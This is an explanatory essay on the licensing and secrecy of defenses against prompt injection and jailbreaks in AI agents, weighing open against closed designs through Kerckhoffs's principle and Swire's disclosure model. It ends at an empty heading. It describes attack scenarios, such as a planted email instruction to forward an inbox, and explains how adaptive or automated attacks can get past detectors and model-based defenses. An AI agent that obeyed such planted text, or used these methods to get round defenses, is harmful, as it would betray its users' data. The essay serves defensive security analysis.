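# Should defenses for AI agents be open or closed? Licensing, secrecy and the evidence

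## What counts as a defense for AI agents, and what do its licenses permit?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it do things like read mail, run code, search a company's files or buy things for its user. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can plant text to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to do what its developer forbids. Many defensive products address both attacks.

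A market has developed for defenses against these attacks. The Agent Security Index (2026), a directory that checks its listings against vendors' own sites, listed 102 tools on November 20, 2026 and labeled 42 of them open source. The others include commercial products and cloud services that customers can use but not inspect. Locksmiths and cryptographers were already arguing in the nineteenth century about whether publishing a defense makes it stronger or weaker. The question is harder to define for AI agents because a defense has several parts and "open" can refer to any of them.

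### A mail assistant and its defenses

An AI assistant might summarize its user's new mail each morning and answer the routine messages. The software around the model fetches the messages, puts them into the model's input with the user's request, and carries out the actions specified in the model's reply. A message from an unknown sender could include, below an ordinary question about an invoice, an instruction for the assistant to forward the confidential messages in the inbox to an outside address. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes nearly the same case. It attributes the weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Both reach the model as text in the same input.

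Detectors are separate models or sets of rules that screen an agent's inputs, outputs or actions, and they can stop a malicious message before the agent's model reads it. Vendors often sell them as "guardrails". Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a small detector with 86 million parameters, labels text as benign or malicious. It can process only 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so longer messages have to be split. Meta limits it to detecting explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. The previous version also had a label for embedded instructions, which Meta dropped because it was too broad to be useful.

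The detector bases its label on a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a message counts as an attack. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless text raised an alarm, Meta found that the detector caught 97.5% of the attacks in an English jailbreak test, compared with 21.2% for the previous version. At that false-alarm rate, an assistant that reads 200 harmless messages a day would block about two of them.

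If the message gets past the detector, the model may still disregard the planted sentence. A hardened model is a language model trained to ignore planted instructions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers do this through further training that rewards secure behavior and through "instruction hierarchies", which set whose instructions prevail when the developer's text conflicts with text from users or third parties. Both methods produce a trained tendency, which can fail in ways that are hard to predict. Security rules written into an agent's instructions are weaker still. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that such rules work as suggestions, since only the model itself applies them.

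System-level defenses assume that the attacker has already fooled the model, and use ordinary software (permissions, a sandbox, a gateway) to control whether the requested action goes ahead. The mail assistant, for example, could be allowed to send mail only to approved recipients, or only after the user confirms each message. The theft in the example requires three things: private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three blocks the attack but also makes the assistant less useful. If it can send mail only to approved recipients, for instance, it cannot write to new people.

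Some designs try to keep more of the agent's usefulness. CaMeL, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, turns the user's request into a small program in a restricted language. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. If an address came from a stranger's message, a policy can forbid sending confidential mail to it, and the interpreter enforces that policy regardless of the message's text.

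The chipmaker NVIDIA takes a more conventional approach with OpenShell, which runs each agent in its own sandbox. According to NVIDIA, security policies apply at the system level, out of the agent's reach. How well that works depends on the whole installation. Pirch and colleagues tested four widely used agents that run on users' own machines, including NemoClaw, which NVIDIA builds on OpenShell. They found that several protections failed in practice, even against an attacker of modest abilities. All four agents enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input, which breaks a basic rule of operating-system design. The researchers concluded that well-known operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the weaknesses.

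Testing tools measure how well other defenses work but don't block attacks themselves. A tester plants instructions in sample messages, runs the assistant on them and counts how often it follows them. The attack success rate is that count divided by the number of attempts. Some vendors instead report a prevention rate, the share of attacks prevented. Meta ran its detectors and three competitors on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, with each detector set so that it reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of the attacks and a smaller version of it 78.4%, while the competing detectors from ProtectAI, Deepset and LLM Warden prevented between 12.9% and 22.2%. Meta makes Prompt Guard 2, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the comparison.

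The risk implied by an attack's success rate depends on the number of tries. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are seldom independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a low success rate may offer little protection when an attacker can easily try many times.

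Tests also differ in whether the attacks respond to the defense. A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the attempt to the particular defense. A detector trained on known attacks can do very well on a static test and much worse against an attacker who adapts. Meta lists adaptive attacks first among Prompt Guard 2's limitations.

### What a maker can publish or hold back

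Most products combine several of these elements, and their makers can publish some parts without the others. One part is the code, the program that receives a message and decides what happens to it. Detectors and hardened models also have weights, the numerical parameters that result from training, and training data, which includes collections of real and invented attacks. Other parts include the settings (thresholds, rules, written policies and lists of approved recipients), the test results, and the test material used to produce them.

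Prompt Guard 2 is partly open. Anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download the weights. Meta describes the training data only in outline, as a mix of open datasets, synthetic injections and material from its own attacks on earlier versions. It publishes the detector's scores, but the jailbreak benchmark behind the 97.5% figure is private. Outsiders can therefore measure how the detector performs on new attacks, but they cannot reproduce Meta's 97.5% result.

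OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that judge content against a written policy and return a verdict with their reasoning. The developer who installs the model writes the policy and can change it without retraining, so a company can run public weights with a private policy. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which remains a separate system. The announcement covers content moderation in general, with examples such as posts about cheating in a video game, and reports only moderation tests. A developer could write a policy against planted instructions, but those tests do not measure how well it would work.

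A system-level defense like OpenShell needs no weights of its own. It divides naturally into the code, which NVIDIA publishes, and the policy, where each company specifies the files and network addresses its agents may access.

Open code can also depend on closed parts. NVIDIA's published toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, places checks at five points in an application, from the user's input through retrieved documents and tool calls to the final output. Some of these checks call outside companies' services. Meta's *LlamaFirewall*, a framework that combines several detectors, also relies on an outside company. One module checks an agent's reasoning for signs that an attacker has redirected it. Running that module requires an access key from Together, a company that hosts models, so reading all of the framework's code does not show everything that contributes to the decision.

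### Open source licenses

Copyright reserves copying and modification to the owner, so others may not reuse even code published on a website until the owner grants a license. The license determines which uses are lawful. For a defense, the uses that matter most are running it, studying it, changing it, passing it on, and selling it to others as a service.

Open source licenses allow all five, for any purpose. The usual standard is the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, has maintained since 1998. It requires access to the source code and the right to modify and redistribute it. It also forbids discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavor, so a license that bars competitors, commercial use or companies above a certain size does not qualify.

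Open-source licenses are either permissive or copyleft. Permissive licenses require little beyond keeping the copyright notice. The MIT License is a few sentences long. Apache 2.0 is longer and adds a patent license from everyone who contributed to the code. Anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent loses that patent license. A security company may take an Apache-licensed detector, improve it, and sell the result without publishing the improvements. OpenAI's model card for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger of its two detectors, advertises the license as free of copyleft restrictions and patent risk. The claim about patent risk goes too far, because Apache 2.0 cannot license patents held by people who didn't contribute to the code.

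Under the GNU General Public License, a copyleft license, anyone who distributes a modified version of the software must offer its source code under the same license. A company that only runs its modified version on its own servers isn't distributing it, so it doesn't have to share the source. The GNU Affero General Public License, also copyleft, adds the requirement that users who interact with a modified version over a network be able to get its source. A vendor could still sell a hosted mail gateway built on Affero-licensed code, but its customers, including any competitor who became one, could ask for the modified code.

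### Source-available licenses

A source-available license lets people read the code but restricts some uses, most often selling a competing service. Three of these licenses are common in business software.

The Elastic License 2.0, which the search company Elastic introduced in 2021, is the shortest. It lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software, but they may not offer it to third parties as a hosted or managed service that provides a substantial part of its features, get around its license keys, or remove its notices. A bank could run such a gateway for its own staff without paying, but a cloud company could not offer it to customers as a hosted service.

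The Business Source License, created by the database company MariaDB, permits copying, modification, redistribution and non-production use. Production use requires either a commercial license or an "additional use grant", a clause in which the vendor states what production use it allows. Two products under this license can therefore have different terms. Each version of the software has a change date, at most four years after its release, when it moves to an open source license compatible with the GPL.

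Sentry, which sells software for tracking errors, wrote the Functional Source License in 2023 as a more uniform alternative. It permits any use except a competing one, which roughly means offering a commercial product that substitutes for the vendor's own or has substantially similar functionality. After two years, each version becomes available under an open source license, either Apache 2.0 or MIT. For a detector whose value lies in recognizing current attacks, a version that old may have little use except as a starting point.

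Some licenses are stricter. PIsberg's *llm-fw*, a small local firewall that inspects traffic between a user's tools and language-model providers, is released under the PolyForm Noncommercial License. A hobbyist may run and modify it, but a company that wants to use it for its mail assistant needs separate permission, even though all the code is public.

### Model licenses and terms of service

Software licenses were not written with model weights in mind, and several AI companies have written their own. Meta's detector is released under the Llama 4 Community License, which allows use, modification and redistribution free of charge, including in commercial services. Its conditions would be unusual for software. Products that contain the model must display "Built with Llama", and anyone who improves a model with Llama material and distributes it must give it a name that begins with "Llama".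 Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Anyone who sues Meta claiming that the model infringes their intellectual property loses the license.

Under the best-known condition, companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out on April 5, 2025, must ask Meta for a license, which Meta may refuse. The clause counts users only at the release date, so as worded it doesn't cover companies that pass 700 million later.

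Meta calls Prompt Guard 2 an open-source tool, but the size clause and the use policy both conflict with the Open Source Definition. A more accurate term is "open weights", which means that people can download and run the parameters, whatever limits the license puts on their use. Calling such products open source is common. The Agent Security Index also labels Meta's collection of defenses open source, so its count of 42 includes at least one product whose weights would not meet the Open Source Definition. OpenAI is more careful and calls gpt-oss-safeguard "open-weight", even though its license is Apache 2.0. According to an OpenAI technical report, a separate usage policy also applies. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI systems, which requires the code and detailed information about the training data as well as the weights.

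Proprietary defenses come with a contract instead of a public license, and the customer may use the service but do little else. The *Terms of Service* (2022) of Check Point, an Israeli security company, are typical. Customers may not copy, modify or resell the technology, or build another product on concepts they find in it. They also may not try to discover "any source code or underlying ideas or algorithms". Companies that want to run the service for their own customers need a separate arrangement. These terms predate Check Point's purchase of Lakera, the startup that built its AI defense, so they show the company's general practice and may differ from the contract for that product.

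AI companies use similar language. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers of its Claude models from reverse engineering the service or using it to build a competing one. The *Terms of Service* of Gray Swan, an AI security company, forbid copying, resale and reverse engineering.

Some software contracts go further and forbid customers to publish test results. These terms are often called DeWitt clauses, after a database researcher whose measurements displeased Oracle in the 1980s. They have a poor record in court. eWeek's *Score One for Benchmarks* reported a New York ruling against Network Associates, then the maker of McAfee antivirus software, which had tried to stop users and publications from releasing results. The magazine wrote that large publishers could generally ignore such clauses, but smaller outlets and hobbyists often gave in. Sellers of AI defenses frequently supply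 the only figures on their products, so such a clause would do real damage there even if no court enforced it.

### Eight defenses and their terms

The table shows the terms of eight current products. A dash means the maker lists no separate license for that part, or the product has no such part.

| Defense | Kind | License of code | License of weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Detector | – | Llama 4 Community License | Meta |
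| LlamaFirewall | Framework of detectors | "Open source", no license named on the package page | Llama 4 Community License for Prompt Guard 2 | Meta |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Detector | – | Apache 2.0, plus a usage policy | OpenAI |
| NeMo Guardrails | Framework of detectors and rules | Apache 2.0 | Varies with the models connected | NVIDIA |
| OpenShell | System-level defense | Apache 2.0 | – | NVIDIA |
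| llm-fw | Detector in a local gateway | PolyForm Noncommercial 1.0.0 | – | PIsberg |
| Azure Prompt Shields | Detector | Proprietary cloud service | Proprietary | Agent Security Index |
| Check Point AI Guardrails (formerly Lakera Guard) | Detector | Proprietary | Proprietary | Mozilla.ai, *Lakera Guard* |

LlamaFirewall is part of Purple Llama, Meta's collection of security tools, and now includes Code Shield, a scanner for insecure code. A March 2025 copy of Purple Llama's license list, held by the public code catalog Ecosyste.ms, puts Code Shield and Meta's test suites under the MIT License and every detector model under one of the Llama licenses. A company that installs LlamaFirewall therefore accepts at least two sets of terms, and the stricter set covers the detector that looks for planted instructions.

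None of the eight is a hardened model. Hardening is a property of a model's weights, so a buyer gets it on the same terms as the model, which for Claude are Anthropic's commercial terms.

### Permission and disclosure

All of these documents restrict only people who intend to obey them, such as customers deciding what to install and competitors deciding what to sell. The person who planted the sentence in the invoice message is already breaking the law, and a clause against reverse engineering or commercial use will not deter them. The practical limits on an attacker are which parts of the defense are visible, which parts anyone can download, and how much a person can learn by sending inputs and watching what happens.

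"Open or closed" therefore covers two questions, what others may lawfully do with a defense (permission) and what they can find out about it (disclosure). The two often go together, but not always. Attackers can read the code of llm-fw as easily as that of NeMo Guardrails, although llm-fw's license forbids commercial use and NeMo Guardrails' license allows nearly everything. If a vendor moved a public detector from Apache 2.0 to the Functional Source License, the change would restrict what competitors may do with it without hiding anything from attackers. Conversely, a company can run gpt-oss-safeguard under a license that permits almost any use and still keep its own policy secret.

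Meta's download form falls somewhere between the two. Meta asks for a full legal name, a date of birth and an organization before it releases the weights of Prompt Guard 2. The form creates a record of who accepted the terms, but it is a weak barrier to a determined attacker, who can give false details or, because the license allows redistribution, get a copy from someone else.

Security researchers describe disclosure by how much access it gives an attacker. An attacker with white-box access can see all of the defense's internals. Anyone who has downloaded Prompt Guard 2 has white-box access to that detector, and can study it and test inputs on a private machine as often as they like without anyone noticing. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the results. Adaptive attacks are possible in both cases, because a black-box attacker can still learn from each result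 and adjust the next attempt. However, each of those attempts goes through a system that its operator may be watching.

Black-box access varies in how much it reveals. Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint* describes how a paying developer's application submits a text and gets back a response that flags threats. Mozilla.ai's documentation for the same service lists an option that also returns the version of the model in use. The stranger who writes to the mail assistant sees much less, perhaps only whether a reply arrives. But that stranger may also be able to become a customer and see what the developer sees.

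Proprietary software can also run outside the vendor's machines. Check Point (2026) offers AI Guardrails for installation in environments that the customer controls, which keeps the customer's data away from Check Point. This also puts a copy of the product on hardware that Check Point does not run, so the company relies partly on a contract to restrict access to software that a cloud service would keep on the vendor's machines.

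A ban on reverse engineering restrains law-abiding people but not someone planning to rob the mail assistant's owner. A university group that wants to know whether a proprietary detector works must get permission, keep to what the terms allow or accept some legal risk.

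## Does Kerckhoffs's principle apply to defenses built from machine learning?

Contracts and licenses do not stop an attacker from finding out how a defense works, so its maker has to decide how much of its security may depend on the attacker not knowing. Cryptographers' standard answer since the nineteenth century has been Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a key that its users can replace. The principle is straightforward to apply to a cipher, which has a key, but a detector or a hardened model may have no equivalent.

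### What Kerckhoffs and Shannon claimed

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs distinguished a cipher that a few people use for a brief exchange from a system that an army's commanders use with one another indefinitely. Commanders cannot change their arrangements whenever they like, and the enemy may capture their papers. Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for such a system. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "secrecy" he meant hiding the physical parts of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines, rather than the key.

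Kerckhoffs argued on practical grounds that the more officers hold a set of secret tables, the more chances the enemy has to capture one, even if every officer is honest. An army that depends on such tables can safely give them only to its most senior commanders, which makes them much less useful. He thought this alone was enough to condemn the code dictionary the French army was then using. He also recalled a Spaniard who stole the cipher of the French general Suchet during the Napoleonic Wars and used it to help retake two towns.

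The third requirement is that users can remember the key without notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their introduction to an English edition, observe that people often forget the part about changing the key. The whole secret belongs in the key because the key can be changed. An army that loses its key can agree on a new one, but replacing a design means inventing, printing and distributing another and teaching officers to use it. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, extends the point to any security system, arguing that each secret is a potential source of failure, so secrets should be few and easy to replace. Kerckhoffs considered replacing the key essential but warned against counting on it during a long campaign.

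In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon made Kerckhoffs's principle precise. He defined a cipher as a set of reversible transformations. The sender chooses one, with a given probability, and uses it to encrypt the message. The key is that choice. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows all the transformations and their probabilities, but not the key. Cryptographers shorten this to "the enemy knows the system" and call it Shannon's maxim. Shannon described the assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

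Shannon also considered an enemy who doesn't know which type of cipher the sender uses, and he treated that uncertainty as part of the key. The same reasoning applies to a company that conceals which detector screens its mail. If ten products are equally plausible, the attacker has only log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits to work out, while a modern cipher key has at least 128.

A large number of possible keys does not make a system secure, because a secret protects a system only to the extent that an attacker has to find it. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, but Shannon estimated that about 30 intercepted letters from an English message are enough to leave essentially one solution.

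Kerckhoffs's principle is about what a system's security may depend on. *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2002), treats whether to publish the design as a separate decision. A weak cipher remains weak after its designer publishes it. Schneier thinks publication helps when a community is able and willing to examine the design, and when other people on the same side can learn from it. Cryptography meets both conditions. He argues that missile guidance does not meet the second, so a government gains little by publishing its guidance algorithms. Kerckhoffs favored openness for a related reason. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries could copy, because officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer mistakes in using them.

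### What could serve as the key?

A secret works as a key if it meets two conditions. An attacker who knows everything else should have practically no chance of success without it. If the secret leaks, it should be easy to restore that protection by replacing it.

A detector's weights are the most obvious candidate for the key. Meta publishes the 86 million parameters of Prompt Guard 2, but another vendor could hide its own. Hidden weights would still fail both conditions. An attacker with black-box access doesn't need to see the weights to search for a message that gets past the detector. Replacing the weights means training a new model, which may share the old one's weaknesses. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a review of research on fully published language models, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) note that attacks developed with a full view of one model can also work on others, sometimes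 unrelated ones.

An operator can change the alarm threshold, which is a single number, in seconds. But this won't stop a malicious message that the detector scores as plainly harmless, because a threshold strict enough to catch it would also flag too many harmless messages.

A private written policy, of the kind gpt-oss-safeguard applies, comes closer to being a key because it is easy to rewrite. But a competent attacker can guess most of what a policy against planted instructions forbids, unlike a random string. Rewriting the policy also does not help if the model misreads the message under both the old and new versions.

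Schneier described a similar difficulty with airline security, which depends on dozens of separate secrets, including the design of the cockpit door, the rules for screening passengers and the settings of the bomb detectors. He concluded that a system whose secrets can't be compressed into one key is fragile, though not impossible to secure. He also argued that a design that has to stay secret is part of the key. By that standard, if a detector would fail once attackers saw its weights, those weights are a key made of millions of numbers that every customer shares.

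A failure does more damage when many users share the same defense. Kerckhoffs pointed out that an enemy who has deciphered one dispatch can immediately read every other dispatch in the same key. Customers who run the same detector with the same settings face a similar risk, because a message that gets past one copy will get past the others. The problem is greater for a hardened model, because its maker may serve the same weights to millions of people, and a company that suffers an attack has no secret of its own to change.

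### Defenses that add a secret

Some defenses try to supply the missing key, for example by using random delimiters. For each incoming message, the software around the mail assistant generates a new random string, places it before and after the stranger's text, and tells the model to treat everything in between as data. If the string has 128 random bits, an attacker has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of guessing it, and so cannot forge the closing delimiter. The string is small, random and easy to replace, as Kerckhoffs wanted.

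However, the attacker may not need the string. The model can read the text between the marks, and only its training makes it likely to ignore instructions there. If it follows them anyway, the attack succeeds even though the string is still secret. By contrast, an enemy who lacks the key to a well-designed cipher has no practical way to recover the message, and that protection doesn't depend on the recipient's judgment.

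Hidden test strings have a similar gap. The software gives a model the suspicious text together with a secret string and an instruction to repeat that string. If the string is missing from the answer, the software rejects the message, on the assumption that something in the text diverted the model. The attacker cannot guess the string, but the test catches only planted text that stops the model from repeating it. A model that passes may still follow the planted instruction when it does its real work.

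*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested delimiters, written security rules, instruction hierarchies and repeating the rules around the untrusted text. In each round, the attacker tried to make the defended model disclose a secret and learned from its responses. Every defense that relied on the model failed, with complete or nearly complete disclosure, although most had looked strong over 25 rounds. Layering several of them reduced the worst severity score from above 0.9 to 0.10. The paper recommends enforcing security boundaries in application code. It also promotes the testing services of Swept AI, a company that stands to gain from the finding that untested defenses fail.

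A key is much more useful when ordinary software checks it. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) proposes a defense of this kind against instructions hidden in other material, such as images. It is designed for agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The defense treats anything a tool extracts from such material as untrusted and prevents it from driving a critical action, without trying to recognize the hidden instructions. Enforcement depends on an HMAC, a short tag that a program computes from some data and a secret key. Forging a valid tag without the key is infeasible.

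The paper gives a proof sketch that reduces the security of the design to the difficulty of forging a tag. This is the sort of guarantee Kerckhoffs's principle calls for. Attackers can study the whole design without being able to forge tags, and an operator who loses the key can generate another. The guarantee covers only critical actions, so someone has to decide correctly which actions are critical. The agent may still read and repeat the hidden text.

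### CaMeL and guarantees without a secret

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the design that turns a user's request into a small program, divides the work between two models, rather than relying on a key, to keep planted text from taking control. One model writes the program from the user's request and never sees the content of untrusted messages. The other extracts information from that content but cannot use any tools.

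Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to send Anna the total from the latest invoice. The planning model writes a program that finds the invoice, has the reading model extract the total, and sends it to Anna. Before each action, CaMeL's interpreter checks where each value came from and who may see it against the policy. If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the instruction cannot add a step, because the planning model wrote the program without reading the invoice. Having the full source code, the weights of both models and the policy does not help an attacker add one.

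The guarantee covers what the agent does, but provides little assurance that its information is true. The reading model can still return a false total, which the program will send to Anna. If the user asks only for a summary of a message, planted text can distort the summary. CaMeL is not designed to stop attacks like this, which change only the text a user reads.

The guarantee also covers only what the policy forbids. If the policy allows the assistant to send confidential files to anyone in the address book, CaMeL will not block it from doing so. When the policy cannot settle a case, the user has to confirm the action, and people who confirm many actions tend to stop reading the requests. CaMeL treats the user's own instructions as trusted, so it does not defend against jailbreaks. It also depends on a correct interpreter, and some information may leak through indirect signals even when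 the interpreter follows the policy. The design is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever this message asks", because the assistant cannot plan the work without reading the untrusted text.

None of these gaps comes from publishing the design. A company could hide its policy as an extra obstacle, but the barrier between planted text and the program would not depend on that secrecy. Similarly, a simpler rule that lets an assistant send mail only to approved recipients restrains a fooled assistant whether or not the attacker knows about it, provided the attacker cannot change the list or take over an approved account.

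### The argument for security by transparency

Detectors and hardened models have no comparable barrier, but there may be good reasons to publish them. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply the computer-security community's long experience with openness to AI. They begin by conceding that a developer who uses the best available protections and then hides the design may well make an attacker's work harder, because the attacker first has to figure out how the system works.

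They object to relying on that advantage as the main protection, because doing so can give developers a false sense of security. They also argue, from decades of experience, that closed development tends to produce weaker designs. Openness lets outsiders find and report flaws. It also encourages developers to state a threat model, which sets out the attacks a system should withstand, under what conditions, and the attacks it does not cover. If an assumption proves wrong, others can quickly identify the designs that depend on it. Hall and colleagues want more statements about a defense's limits, such as Meta's warning that adaptive attacks may defeat Prompt Guard 2.

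Hall and colleagues' third argument is that open security practices can help people trust software whose code they will never read, much as certification and testing help people trust bridges and medicines they cannot evaluate. Someone who writes to a company, for instance, usually has no say in which assistant reads the letter or which detector protects that assistant.

Their historical example is anonymized data. Companies once published supposedly anonymous records of their users, and researchers then identified people in data from AOL and Netflix. These attacks persuaded the industry and researchers that the anonymization methods were unreliable. Researchers also developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a published result can reveal about any one person. The move from detectors toward designs like CaMeL resembles this history because repeated failures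 have led researchers to seek narrower protections that they can prove.

Hall and colleagues also identify an exception to the comparison with security. AI developers often optimize a measurable score as a proxy for what they want, and disclosing the score can make it easier to game. The paper includes the scores behind guardrails in this concern, and finds no good parallel in traditional security. The exception is a large one for defenses built from machine learning, because a detector is little more than such a score. Hall and colleagues add that anyone who examines a system without its metrics will understand it poorly, so secrecy has a drawback here too. Their paper discusses transparency in AI generally and does not measure whether publishing a detector makes it easier to defeat.

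### Four differences from open-source software

Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich challenge the comparison with open-source software more directly. They identify four ways in which language models differ from ordinary programs, considering models whose developers publish the weights, training data and training pipeline. Defenses for agents also include small classifiers and conventional software, so each difference needs checking against the kind of defense in question.

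Users can often verify open-source software by rebuilding it from the source code and checking that the result matches the distributed program bit for bit. This is impractical for a large language model, because training costs too much and two runs with the same code and data will almost certainly produce different weights. Users therefore have to trust that the published weights came from the published data, and that nobody planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior. The same is true of a model of this size that has been hardened against attacks.

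A small detector may be easier to verify. Zingg and colleagues report that researchers have made verifiable training work for models with about 1 billion parameters, though checking it takes a lot of computing power. Prompt Guard 2 has less than a tenth as many parameters, but Meta describes its training data only in outline, which is the immediate obstacle to checking it. Even a complete release might not be enough if the maker built the detector on an existing model, since users would also have to trust that model's origins. Users can check a gateway written as ordinary code with the methods already available for software.

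Most software fixes change only a few lines and go out through established update systems. Zingg and colleagues find no equally reliable repair for language models. Further training on a failure may leave the weakness in place or merely hide it, and retraining from scratch each time a weakness is found is too expensive. This is a serious problem for hardened models. A company that runs the model on its own machines can at least replace it for all customers at once, but people who have downloaded a model may never hear about the new version.

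An 86-million-parameter detector is far cheaper to retrain, and its operator can block a known attack with a simple rule in the meantime. But a detector learns from examples, so adding one successful attack to its training data does not guarantee that it will catch a slightly different one. Correcting a faulty permission check in a gateway, by contrast, closes that hole wherever people install the update. Records of actual repairs are needed to tell whether people install it promptly.

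People who run vulnerable software usually suffer from the vulnerability themselves, so they have a reason to update. Jailbreaks can instead harm third parties, and a person who wants a model's help with a weapon has no reason to install a safer version. When the weights are public, nobody can take the old version back, and that person can also remove the safety training from a private copy or not run the detector.

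This objection is much weaker for prompt injection, where the attacker targets somebody else's agent. The stranger who writes to the mail assistant can alter a downloaded copy of its model or switch off a downloaded detector, but that doesn't affect the copies protecting the inbox. The inbox's owner is the likely victim and has good reason to update. Zingg and colleagues describe this difference between jailbreaks and prompt injection in their threat model. But when they weigh the two attacks together, they say openness favors attackers because patching is difficult and third parties are harmed. Only the patching argument applies fully to prompt injection. Some third-party harm remains, for example when an assistant leaks letters from a company's customers and the company suffers little of the harm.

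Programmers write software so that other people can understand and maintain it, so reviewers might find flaws in a gateway's permission checks by reading the code, although bugs can still go unnoticed for years. Publishing a model's weights and training data does not let reviewers find flaws by reading them, because the weights have no clear connection to particular behaviors and the data may be too large to inspect closely.

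A small detector's weights are no easier to read than a hardened model's, but its job is narrower. It returns a label or a score, which testers can compare with the right answer over many thousands of messages. Anyone with the weights, including an attacker, can run these tests privately and repeatedly. A hardened model is harder to test because the same planted instruction may lead to different actions depending on the task, the tools and the rest of the conversation. Published weights still help researchers. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that much of what is known about attacks on language models, including closed ones, came from work on open-weight models.

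Zingg and colleagues also accept the usual case for open source when it is applied to the pipeline, the code that prepares data and trains, loads and serves a model. Outsiders can read this code and find mistakes or malicious additions. For instance, researchers have found models on the sharing platform Hugging Face that came with malicious loading scripts. By the same reasoning, public review can improve a gateway and the parts of a detector that split long messages, apply the threshold and handle failed checks. But Zingg and colleagues also cite some evidence that access to a model's guardrails raises the success rate of attacks, so publishing a pipeline can help attackers as well as reviewers.

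## When does hiding a defense help, in theory?

Publishing a defense informs both attackers and defenders, and secrecy helps when attackers would gain more. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire sorts security problems by how much each side gains from disclosure. When defenders learn a lot and attackers learn little, he places the problem in the open source category. The opposite case belongs with military secrets, such as ship movements. When both sides gain a lot, defenders may do best to share the information only among themselves. When neither gains much, the information is in effect already in the public domain.

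### Swire's first attack and the millionth

Swire thinks that soldiers and programmers disagree about secrecy because they face different numbers of attacks. A hidden defense works best against someone who has never met it, and it loses value as attackers return and learn. How quickly it loses value depends on how well hiding stops a first attack, how many attacks come, how much attackers learn from each, how much they tell one another, and how easily the defender can change the defense. For example, an attacker could use software to send millions of differently worded messages to a detector whose weights and settings the vendor keeps secret.

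Hiding a detector does help against an attacker's first message. Without a copy to practice on, the attacker has to guess, and may well start with known attacks like those the detector's maker trained it to catch.

Attackers can soon reduce this advantage by making many attempts. If only one message in 100,000 gets through, a million messages will produce about ten successes. Sending them costs little when software writes them, whereas an army loses soldiers when it attacks a hidden position and fails.

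How much an attacker learns from an attempt depends on what the system returns, which is usually more for a paying customer than for a stranger. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought the amount learned was harder to estimate than Swire suggested. He warned that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate.

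An attacker who finds a message that gets past the detector can sell or publish it for others to use. The first message that another customer with the same setup receives from a new attacker may therefore be the result of a million earlier tries.

Changing the defense (alteration, the last variable) can restore some of the surprise, but only if the change comes soon enough and blocks messages that worked before. A monthly update gives little protection if the attacker's software can repeat its search in an afternoon.

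By these measures, secrecy is unlikely to help a detector under automated attack much unless its operator can limit the number of tries or what each one reveals. Whether an operator can do that was already in dispute when Swire circulated his draft. *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), a message to the Full Disclosure mailing list, was part of an exchange about the objection that an attacker needs only one copy of a program and can run it as often as necessary. Swire answered that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access to it. The objection applies to a detector that customers install on their own machines, and Swire's answer applies to one that a vendor hosts and monitors.

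Swire also considers how defenders receive improvements. Disclosure helps defenders less in an army, where commanders know who is on their side and can order everyone to adopt a better defense. It helps more when there are many independent users and defenders can't inform them without also informing the enemy. A hosted detector is like an army in this respect, because its vendor can repair it without telling the public, but people can attack it as often as they can attack ordinary software.

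The model gives no way to add up these considerations. Shostack called it "semi-mathematical" because it ranks its variables as high or low without numbers. Swire compared the open source view to the strongest version of the efficient-market hypothesis, in which prices already reflect all information, public and private. On that view, publishing a flaw gives attackers no new information. Shostack replied that attackers need only enough information to succeed, and that it is hard to know how well the underground market supplies it. Swire accepted that if partial information is enough, there is less reason to withhold the rest.

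### Anderson's equivalence result

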